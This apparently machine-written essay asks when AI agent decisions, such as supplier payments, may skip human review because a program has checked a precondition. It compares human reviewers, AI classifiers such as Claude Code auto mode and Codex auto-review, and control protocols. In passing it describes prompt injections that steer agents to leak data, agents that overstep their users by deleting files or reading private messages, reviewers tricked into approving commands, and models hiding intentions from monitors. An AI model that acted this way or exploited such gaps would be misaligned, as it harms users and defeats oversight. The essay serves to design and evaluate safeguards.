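# Letting AI decisions skip human review when a checkable property holds

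## What it means for a checked property to replace a reviewer

Organizations increasingly let AI systems make decisions with direct effects, such as paying an invoice, changing a customer's order or merging new code into a product. Many of these systems are agents, which are language models connected to software tools so that they can act, observe the result and act again. The usual safeguard is human review, in which the agent proposes an action that takes effect only if a person reads and approves it.

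Human review works as long as people can keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked for twice as many merged code changes per engineer. The company reached that target in the tenth month, by which time AI was writing most of the changes. Each reviewer's load had doubled, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The study shows that human review comes under strain when code is produced faster than people can read it. It doesn't show that thinner review did damage, since the rate at which developers later reversed changes stayed flat.

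People who approve an agent's actions one at a time can face too many requests to review carefully, or requests that give them too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files partly to the user's own review. In 80 of them, the user had switched on a mode that allows every action, because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study, contrasts a guard that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, where the tired reviewer clicks through a malicious action late in the queue just as they did everything before it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent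 systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that matter as agents begin to interact.

A fixed rule can determine which AI decisions people need not review. Under the rule considered here, a decision takes effect without human review only if a program has confirmed that the particular case has the stated properties. Every other case is sent to a reviewer or refused.

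A *precondition* is a property of a case that a program can check before a decision takes effect. The *license* is the rule that lets the decision take effect without human review once a program has found that the precondition holds. The *gate* is the program that checks the precondition and admits or stops the decision. Its *evidence* is the facts, proof or certificate it uses to conclude that the precondition holds. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that the gate admits without review. A *false license* is a harmful decision that the gate admits.

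### A payment through the gate

Suppose an agent handles an organization's supplier payments and proposes 10,000 of them a month. At three minutes apiece, reading them all would take 500 hours, or about three people doing nothing else. The organization licenses a payment if all of the following hold:

1. The payee's account is in a register of verified bank accounts and has not changed for 30 days.
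2. The invoice matches an order and a delivery record.
3. The amount is at most 5,000.
4. The department stays within its budget after the payment.

A program can check each condition by comparing records, without judging whether the purchase was sensible. The first condition guards against a common fraud in which someone posing as a supplier asks for future payments to go to a new account. The 30 days give the real supplier, or someone in accounts, time to object. The cap limits the loss from any single mistake.

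On 14 May the agent proposes to pay 3,200 to a packaging firm for 400 crates. The gate checks the details of the proposal against records it looks up itself. The firm's account is in the register and was last changed 14 months ago. The order is for 400 crates at 8 each, which matches the invoiced amount, and the warehouse recorded 400 crates arriving on 9 May. The amount is under the cap, and paying it will reduce the department's remaining budget from 11,000 to 7,800. The gate releases the payment without anyone seeing it.

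The same afternoon, the agent proposes to pay 4,100 to a glassware supplier that the organization has used for six years. The order, delivery, amount and budget are all fine, but the supplier's account in the register changed nine days ago. The gate stops the payment and sends it to a reviewer along with the condition that failed. The reviewer calls the supplier on the number in the original contract. The gate can't determine whether the supplier really has moved banks, and doesn't need to, because the condition is false either way. If the agent attached an email stating that the accounts department had confirmed the new details, the gate would still stop the payment, because text in a proposal isn't evidence.

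*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a working gate of this kind for agents that serve customers and use business software. The gate takes its facts from the organization's own database and a log of earlier events, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer has agreed. It denies any action that no rule permits. It also *fails closed*, meaning it withholds permission when evidence is missing, malformed or out of date. A careless program can get this wrong. If a rule requires that the payee *not* be on a list of blocked accounts and the list fails to load, the program finds no match and treats the rule as satisfied. LEANGUARD's gate distinguishes "false" from "could not be evaluated" and allows an action only if every relevant check ran without error.

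If 7,000 of the month's 10,000 payments pass, coverage is 70% and people read the other 3,000. Coverage matters because a gate can avoid false licenses by stopping nearly everything. In one test, Sankar and colleagues gave the gate permissions to read data but none to change it. Attacks that directly planted malicious instructions succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9% without the gate. The agents' success rate at ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because many of those tasks required changing a record. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required this, their success rate stayed about the same and most attacks still failed. So how much a strict gate reduces success at ordinary tasks depends heavily on how well its permissions fit those tasks.

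### Two kinds of false license

A harmful payment can pass the gate when the precondition does not hold but the check wrongly finds that it does. For example, someone with access to the register might enter a fraudulent account and backdate the entry by a year. The account is nine days old, but the gate reads a date from last May and releases the money. A forged delivery record or a programming error in the date comparison would have the same effect. The organization can address these failures by restricting who writes to the register, taking the date from a log that nobody can edit, and testing the program more thoroughly. Rewriting the four conditions would not help, because they would have stopped this payment if the gate had received accurate information and checked it correctly.

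A payment can also do harm when the precondition held. Suppose a supplier sends the same invoice twice. The account is old, the order and the delivery are genuine, the amount is small and the budget has room. The second payment meets all four conditions, just as the first did, so the organization pays twice. The gate worked as designed, and better protection for the register would not have prevented the error. The license needs a fifth condition, that no earlier payment settled this invoice. Sometimes no added condition would catch the problem. If a manager and a supplier agree to order goods that nobody needs, every record may be in order, and the organization may have to send that class of purchase back to human review.

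Whether a failure counts as a false precondition or as a true but insufficient one depends partly on how the precondition is worded. If the first condition were "the register *shows* no change for 30 days", the backdated entry would satisfy it, and the fraud would count as the second kind. It is better to state preconditions about the world (the account has not changed) and treat the register as evidence for them. Otherwise a corrupted record can look like a badly chosen rule, and the people who could fix the record may not hear about it.

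Both problems turned up in a single audit by Sankar and colleagues, who had proved mathematically that their gate's decisions follow its rules. They had a language model judge look for breaches of the written policy in simulated customer-service episodes, and it flagged 88 episodes in which the gate had admitted every executed call. Some flags were the judge's own mistakes. Others came from faulty evidence, because a model standing in for the customer's confirmation screen had recorded approvals incorrectly. Still others concerned policy requirements that the gate's rules did not include. A breach of policy isn't always a harm, but the audit shows that breaches can get past a gate that provably follows its rules, because the proof covers neither the accuracy of the evidence nor the choice of rules.

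### Where the idea comes from

The word "precondition" comes from the theory of programming. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), introduced the notation

$$P\,\{Q\}\,R$$

which means that if the assertion *P* is true before program *Q* starts, then *R* will be true when *Q* finishes. For the payment agent, let *P* be the four conditions, *Q* the payment, and *R* the result that the organization wants: it has paid a debt that it really owed, to the party it owed, once. Now suppose that a payment goes through and *R* turns out false. Then either *P* was false at the start, or the statement *P*{*Q*}*R* is itself false. These are the two kinds of false license, and logically there is no third.

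Hoare also gives a rule that is useful for repairs. If *P* is a precondition for a program to produce some result, then so is any assertion that implies *P*. An organization can therefore add conditions to a sound license without making it unsound, though the license will then cover fewer decisions. The analogy is weaker when it comes to proof. Hoare derived his statements from axioms about arithmetic and about how a computer assigns values, and there are no axioms about suppliers. The claim that four matching records lead to a proper payment is empirical, and the double invoice shows that it is false. Even for ordinary programs, Hoare offered the method only where the user's intentions "can be described rigorously".

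Hoare's notation does not specify who does the checking or whether anyone can bypass it. Computer security researchers took up those questions a few years later. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported the findings of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different clearances could safely share one computer. The panel assumed that some legitimate users would be malicious. It proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that the system invoke it every time, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

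A payment gate needs all of these. If the agent can edit the register, it can write its own permission. If it also has a login for the bank's website, it can bypass the gate. The size requirement is the easiest to neglect. Anderson applied it to a Honeywell operating system of the time, which had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions and mostly ran in a mode that suspended the check on memory access. The panel thought that no one could certify such a system, and attackers had already broken into it in tests. Complete testing is feasible for four comparisons between records, but not for a language model that reads and assesses the invoice. Anderson also made clear that the concept works only if the system has correctly identified its users and its communications are secure. Similarly, the payment gate works only if somebody verified the accounts before they entered the register.

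Someone still has to show that a case qualifies. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) gives that work to the party that wants permission. Necula considers a computer that receives a program from an untrusted source. The receiver publishes a safety policy listing the permitted operations and the conditions for each, and the supplier must send a formal proof that the program obeys the policy. The receiver works out from the program what the proof has to establish, checks the proof with a short, simple algorithm, and can then run the program any number of times without further safety checks. Finding a proof may take extensive analysis or human help, but checking one is quick. The receiver has to trust only the checker and the soundness of its own policy, not the supplier, because any alteration to the program or the proof is, in Necula's words, "either detected or harmless".

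The payment agent and the gate can divide the work in the same way. The agent can do the tedious work of finding the order and delivery record that belong to an invoice, then give the gate their reference numbers to look up. But this check guarantees less than checking a proof does. A proof about a program contains everything needed to check it, while a delivery record is a report about events at a warehouse, and a forged one can match the order exactly. The gate's *trusted base*, everything that must work as assumed for its verdict to be reliable, therefore includes the people and systems that write the records.

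Researchers have since extended Necula's scheme to the actions of AI agents. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a checked proof for each action, on the grounds that having a person approve every action defeats much of the purpose of delegating. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an action should be trusted on the evidence it carries, whatever its origin. Ciliberto and colleagues note that enforcement cannot repair an agreement with the wrong terms, and Gabbay similarly notes that a certificate does not establish that the specification was the right one.

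### The other rules on offer

An organization with more decisions than readers has other ways to choose what goes unread, and many already use one:

- Sampling: people review a random share of the decisions, and the rest take effect unread.
- Risk tiers: the organization groups decisions by possible harm and gives each group one level of review.
- Confidence thresholds: a decision goes unreviewed if a model's score for it is above a cut-off.
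- AI reviewers: a second model approves or blocks each action by judgment, without a proof or fixed rule.
- Control protocols: the organization follows a procedure for using a model safely on the assumption that it may be working against its overseers.

In practice, rules combine different kinds of test. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions, which combines a tier with a threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that sends an action to a person if its estimated chance of success is below a cut-off, if it is irreversible, or if it costs more than a set budget. A program can check the cost against a record and irreversibility against a list of irreversible actions, so both tests could serve in a precondition. The estimated chance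 of success is different because it depends on what the agent believes. An agent that has believed a fraudster's email may rate the payment as very likely to succeed, but its mistake does not change the recorded date, nine days ago, of the last change to the supplier's account.

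## What human reviewers, AI reviewers and control protocols catch

A license replaces a reviewer, so before adopting one an organization should know how many harmful decisions its reviewers stop. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful decisions sent to a reviewer that the reviewer stops. An *escaped error* is a harmful decision that takes effect, whether a gate admitted it or a reviewer missed it. Replacing payment reviewers with a gate that admits two frauds in ten leads to more escaped errors if the reviewers stop nine frauds in ten, but far fewer if they stop only one in ten.

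### People compared with a classifier

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested people and an AI reviewer on the same commands. Its coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked the user's permission before running most commands. In a newer setting called auto mode, a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks commands instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the evidence behind the company's decision to make auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers.

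A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused to approve it. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

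The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers did little to make up for the classifier's blind spots, blocking only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%, well below their overall rate. The other 110 got past both. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved so many, since they approved roughly five in six even early in a session.

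Part of the trouble may be the kind of question people are asked. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent submits before starting work. These figures don't measure how often users catch bad decisions, because most prompts concern harmless commands, so rejecting few of them is partly correct, and users may reject a plan just because they want something different. Still, the contrast suggests that people who click through prompts will push back when a decision seems worth their attention. A payment gate that refers a few cases, each with the condition that failed, might get more attention from reviewers than one that refers everything.

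One weakness of the experiment is that the testers had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic's second comparison partly addresses this by using real work from May and June 2026. The company took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. A grade of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

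But nobody assigned those users to a mode at random. A developer might keep manual approval on because they are working on a live database, and the manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good. A model also assigned the grades, and the percentages describe flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use. In both comparisons, a company was testing its own product. The direction of the results is easier to believe than their size, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

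### How much better human review can be

Independent researchers have found higher catch rates on other tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. Some of the seven did little harm, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants allowed. But about a third let the agent read private messages, and about a third let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

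For another group in Yan's study, a model approved routine actions and referred the rest to people. It referred all seven oversteps, but people then approved 46.1% of them. A payment gate could fail in the same way if it stopped the glassware payment and the person reviewing it then approved it.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were later asked about. Writing rules didn't help much when most of them left the decision for later.

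How much reviewers catch depends a good deal on what they can see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices and is told to send the outside auditor only summary totals. Misled by text in a vendor's note, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the request doesn't show that the contents came from the raw invoices.

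Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers a mixture of safe and unsafe requests like this one, using four versions of the approval screen. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, and 32.5% when the screen showed the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier events. They approved 24.2% when the screen combined the same facts into one statement of the consequence, although with 20 people per screen, this last improvement could be due to chance. Compared with the conventional prompt, the combined statement also raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33 and lowered approval of legitimate requests from 91.7% to 85.8%.

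These figures probably overstate how well human review works, because half of the requests were malicious. Reviewers who find a problem in about half of the requests have good reason to keep looking. An accounts clerk may go weeks without seeing a fraud, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for such rare events.

The invoice that a supplier sends twice poses the same problem. A reviewer who sees only the second payment cannot reliably catch the duplicate, but a program that checks the payment history can.

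Hossain and colleagues also built a program of roughly this kind. It records which files derive from which data and blocks an action if the result would break the user's stated policy, or if the record is too incomplete to tell. In 120 malicious runs with one agent, the program cut the number of runs with an unsafe effect from 52 to 6. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks with the program, down from 104 without it. The program and the volunteers were tested on different cases, so their results can't be compared directly. The results do show that such a program can stop most harm when its evidence is good, with only a small drop in the number of harmless tasks completed. When part of the event log was missing, the agent completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks, because the program blocked whatever it couldn't evaluate.

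Expert reviewers may do better than volunteers, but wrong AI advice can mislead them too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. The share of correct ratings by very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the advice was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Approving a payment, for example, takes one click, while querying it may mean finding a contract and phoning the supplier.

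An organization cannot learn its catch rate by asking its reviewers, because they can be confident even when they miss errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes faulty. Participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but they often missed faults that left the checks passing, and remained highly confident while doing so. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found in a 12-person test that a redesigned record of an agent's work helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. An organization can measure the catch rate by giving reviewers known bad cases, as Anthropic did.

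### What AI reviewers miss

The classifier's 89% applies to commands that were clearly dangerous. Its performance on less obvious harm depends partly on what information it has. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. This keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision. A fast filter checks each command first and tends to block when unsure. If it flags a command, the classifier checks it again with more reasoning.

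On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, this process wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. That is about nine actions, so the percentage is rough. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. A request to "clean up" some proposed code changes, for example, doesn't clearly authorize the agent to overwrite their history. Deciding what a vague request permits takes judgment, which the payment license avoids by requiring an order on record.

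Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier. The classifier's miss rate across the shared attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw fell from 12% to 7%. Much of the work was giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. A program can look up such facts, and an organization could also put them in a precondition.

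In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode in April on tasks where the user's aim was clear but its scope was not. Of the actions the classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. These results don't contradict Anthropic's figures, because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous cases and Anthropic strengthened the classifier afterwards. But a catch rate for one sort of harm shouldn't be applied to another, since an AI reviewer that recognizes a command to wipe a disk may be much worse at judging whether 400 crates is a sensible order.

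In the same test, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows edits to files inside the project folder. That rule is a license with an easily checked precondition, but some of the edits went further than the user had authorized. These were false licenses, because the precondition held but wasn't enough to ensure that the edit was authorized. Improving the classifier would not have stopped these edits, since they skipped it.

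Sometimes the text of an action doesn't contain enough information for any reviewer to judge it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command invokes. They used 682 tasks to test five approval systems that judge requests and commands by their text. Between 14.8% and 18.8% of tasks ended in harm, depending on the system, compared with 19.7% with no approval system. Auto mode had the lowest rate, although they ran its classifier on a substitute model.

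Wu and colleagues then paired 102 dangerous tasks with harmless ones that had the same request and command. A language model reading the full dialogue blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. Better evidence was more important than stricter instructions. When they ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and gave the model a record of what had changed, harm fell to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked only 1.0% of the harmless ones.

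Two payment proposals can have identical invoices and amounts even though one supplier's bank account is years old and the other's changed last week. Someone has to check the register to tell them apart. This has to happen before the organization sends the money, because it can't undo the transfer.

Anthropic also reports a test of *prompt injection*, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions planted by an attacker. The company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average when Claude models ran without the classifier, so the classifier had little to catch, and the test is better evidence about the models than about the classifier. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) responded to the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He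 agreed that the new setting was better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands had still got through, and wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

### A checked boundary in front of an AI reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted environment in which it can read files, change files in a designated folder and run local commands, but cannot use the network. To do anything outside these limits, it has to ask for permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which a separate model answers those requests in place of the user.

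In an illustrative snapshot of use inside the company, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The AI reviewer reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

The sandbox is a checked precondition, because software enforces its limits without considering whether an action is wise. Coverage in the snapshot is therefore 92.8%. The sandbox removed 9,280 possible interruptions, and the AI reviewer removed 717 more. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the proportions depend on how an organization uses and configures the system, but in this example the checked property removed most of the interruptions. An AI reviewer's approvals do not add to coverage, because they rest on a model's judgment. If an AI reviewer approved 2,900 of the 3,000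 payments that the gate had stopped, coverage would still be 70%.

The reviewer's seven denials in 720 actions don't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful, so Trębacz and colleagues tested it on constructed cases. It denied 90.3% of cases where the agent was overeager and 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when other kinds were included, such as deleting or tampering with data, though most of the additional misses were less serious.

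They also warn that testers had misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that nobody should treat the reviewer as a guarantee of security. It never sees what happens inside the sandbox. It also isn't meant to protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, since such a model could make a request that looks harmless. Organizations worried about this need another approach.

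### What control protocols assume

Control protocols are meant for a model that may be hiding its intentions. In the general approach, as *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) summarizes it, a weaker model that the organization trusts scores how suspicious each of the capable model's outputs is, and people audit the outputs with the highest scores. In some versions, the trusted model's own output replaces a suspicious action. Researchers evaluate a protocol by having one team design it and another play the part of a model trying to get past it.

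The main advantage is that people spend their limited time where it seems most useful. Suppose the accounts department can read 300 of the month's 10,000 payments carefully. If frauds are rare, reading 300 at random would catch few of them, while reading the 300 most suspicious could catch most, provided that the scores rank frauds near the top. Any fraud ranked below the top 300 still takes effect unread, and reviewers may not stop every fraud they read, so the human catch rate still matters.

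A license checks conditions rather than estimating suspicion, so the verdict on a payment is the same whether the agent is honest, mistaken or hostile, as long as the agent can't tamper with the records or bypass the gate. But the gate doesn't check anything outside its conditions. If a supplier's orders doubled in a month, all four payment conditions could still hold, though a model looking for suspicious patterns might flag the increase.

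An organization can therefore use both. It could score the 7,000 payments that meet the conditions and have people read the most suspicious 100 before the money leaves, which would reduce coverage from 70% to 69%. The combination is most useful if the two checks tend to miss different frauds. They may, since one relies on the bank register and the other on patterns in the agent's behavior, but the overlap is still worth measuring because Anthropic's testers caught few of the classifier's misses. A high score can send a payment to a person even when every condition holds, but a low score shouldn't release a payment that fails a condition.

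## Choosing between sampling, risk tiers, confidence thresholds and preconditions

Reviewers can stop a harmful decision only if it reaches them. The number of escaped errors therefore depends on the catch rate and also on how many of the harmful decisions the organization sends to review. Suppose that 100 of the month's 10,000 payments are bad and that the accounts department has time to read 2,000. If a share *s* of the bad payments is among those 2,000, and reviewers stop a share *r* of the bad payments they read, then

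$$\text{escaped errors} = 100\,(1 - s\,r)$$

If the department picks its 2,000 payments at random, *s* is 0.2, so reviewers see 20 of the 100 bad payments. At a catch rate of 70%, they stop 14 and the other 86 go through. If the department could send all 100 bad payments to review, 30 would still go through. Sampling, risk tiers, confidence thresholds and preconditions are different ways of picking the 2,000, and each requires different information.

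### Random sampling

An organization can sample at random with only a complete list of payments and a draw that nobody can predict. It doesn't need to know what a bad payment looks like, but *s* can't exceed the fraction of payments that people read.

Random sampling is more useful for measurement. Every payment is equally likely to be selected, so the proportion of bad payments in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the proportion in the whole month, meaning that it would be right on average over many samples. Payments picked because they look risky can't give this estimate. If a good rule puts 90 of the 100 bad payments into a review pile of 2,000, then 4.5% of the pile is bad, compared with 0.125% of the 8,000 unread payments. Applying the pile's rate to all 10,000 payments would give an estimate of 450 bad payments a month, and reading the pile would never reveal the ten outside it.

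Even with a random sample, the estimated number of errors will be too low if reviewers miss some. With a 70% catch rate, they would find about 14 of the 20 bad payments in the sample, which suggests 70 a month instead of 100. At 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, they would find about three, which suggests about 14 a month. An organization should examine sampled payments more thoroughly than usual, or correct the estimate using a measured catch rate. Finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove safety either, because the upper bound on risk stays above zero, as Lonkar (2026) proves in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*.

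### Risk tiers

Canada's federal government uses four risk tiers for systems that make or support administrative decisions about people and businesses. Before using such a system, a department completes the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. This questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. The final percentage determines the project's tier, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact).

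The level determines what the department must do. The version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in force until June 2025 allowed decisions at Levels I and II to take effect without direct human involvement, but required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The June 2025 amendments mainly strengthened transparency, accountability and testing, and the current questionnaire still ties human involvement to the level.

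The mitigation deduction can change the level of a project near a boundary. A project with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. With the deduction, its score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. Under the earlier version of the directive, nobody would then have to take part in its decisions. Under the tool's instructions, departments that don't know an answer choose the lowest-scoring option, so missing information can also lower the level. A gate that fails closed instead stops the payment when a fact is missing.

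Canada's levels apply to whole projects, so the department would review either all 10,000 payments or none. Tiers for agents usually apply to types of action. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses three tiers. The agent acts alone if an action is low-risk and reversible, acts and notifies an operator if the risk is medium, and waits for approval if the action is high-risk or irreversible. But a companion AWS guide, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, lists financial transactions among the operations that need stricter approval, and that again covers every payment.

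To choose 2,000 payments, the organization needs a finer division, and the obvious one is by amount. Reading the 2,000 largest is convenient because it requires no knowledge of which payments are likely to be wrong, but it is weak for the same reason. If the cut-off were 4,500, the payment of 4,100 to the glassware supplier would go out unread, even though the supplier's bank account changed nine days earlier.

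### Confidence thresholds

Confidence thresholds are a form of *selective prediction*, in which a model decides only the cases it is likely to get right and leaves the rest to people. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often trace the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out how a system should weigh the harm of mistakes against the harm of declining to answer.

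Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, give the standard definitions. Let *q(x)* be the model's confidence in its decision on case *x*, and let *τ* be the threshold. Then

$$\text{coverage} = P\big(q(x) \ge \tau\big), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P\big(\text{wrong} \mid q(x) \ge \tau\big)$$

Selective risk is the error rate among unreviewed decisions. Raising *τ* reduces coverage and, if higher scores mean fewer errors, reduces selective risk too. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the *risk–coverage curve*. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a program that judges whether people or AI wrote academic peer reviews. With a threshold of 0.80, it classified 79% of the reviews automatically and got 94.7% of those right. In the payment example, if the 2,000 payments with the lowest scores include 60 of the 100 bad ones,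 sending those 2,000 to review gives 80% coverage and a selective risk of 40 in 8,000, or 0.5%, which is half the overall rate of bad payments.

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the decisions it scores at 0.8 are correct. Luo and colleagues point out that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good selective prediction, which depends on ranking right decisions above wrong ones. If 99% of payments are good, a model that scores every payment 0.99 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are no better than random sampling for choosing which ones to review. A model that scores every good payment 0.6 and every bad one 0.5 is badly calibrated but ranks them perfectly. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports a milder case in practice, where one model's confidence scores did well on a standard measure of probability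 accuracy, but its most confident decisions weren't reliable enough to be very useful for automation.

Language models vary widely in how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 20 models 524 test questions and asked each model whether it would keep or withdraw each answer and whether it would bet on it. The study reports accuracy on the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, which corresponds to releasing 8,000 payments out of 10,000. Those figures imply that the other 20% of answers contained 63% of the wrong answers for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the 20 models, 55% for GPT-5.4, 43% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. Random selection would give 20%. Opus answered more questions correctly than Sonnet but was worse at identifying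 its own mistakes.

For DeepSeek-R1 the share was below 1%, because its confidence tended to be lower on correct answers than on wrong ones. Of the answers it withdrew, 98.6% were correct, compared with 25.3% of those it kept, so reviewing its least confident answers would have caught far fewer errors than reviewing the same number at random. The test used general questions and a coarse four-step confidence scale, and newer models may do better. Still, the results suggest that the 0.6 used for the payment agent is optimistic unless the organization has measured it.

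Asking a model to check its own answers can improve the ranking of those answers by confidence, but the size of the improvement depends on the task. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a self-check by one small model cut the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1% on a set of science questions. On questions designed to elicit common false beliefs, the same model's error rate fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a simpler score based on the probability of the answer's text did better.

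A threshold can also treat groups of people differently. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) warns that a single cut-off can send more requests to human review in some languages than in others, so speakers of those languages get less automation and possibly longer waits. A supplier could wait longer for payment because its invoices are in a language the model reads less well.

### Where to put the threshold

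If review capacity is fixed, the organization can simply read the 2,000 payments with the lowest scores, and only the ranking matters. If it can hire more reviewers or put them to other work, it can compare costs instead. Lonkar's rule does this. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong decision, *c* the cost of a review, and *r*<sub>H</sub> the risk of error that remains after review. Releasing a decision has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*L*, while reviewing it costs *r*<sub>H</sub>*L* + *c*, so review pays when

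$$q < 1 - r_H - \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose that reviewing a payment of 3,200 costs 2 and leaves a 0.3% risk of error. Review is then worth its cost if the model's confidence, *q*, is below about 99.6%. Less accurate reviewers leave more risk, so fewer payments are worth reviewing. Calibration matters here because the formula uses *q* as a real probability. A model that routinely reports 99.9% would send almost nothing to review, even if it were often wrong.

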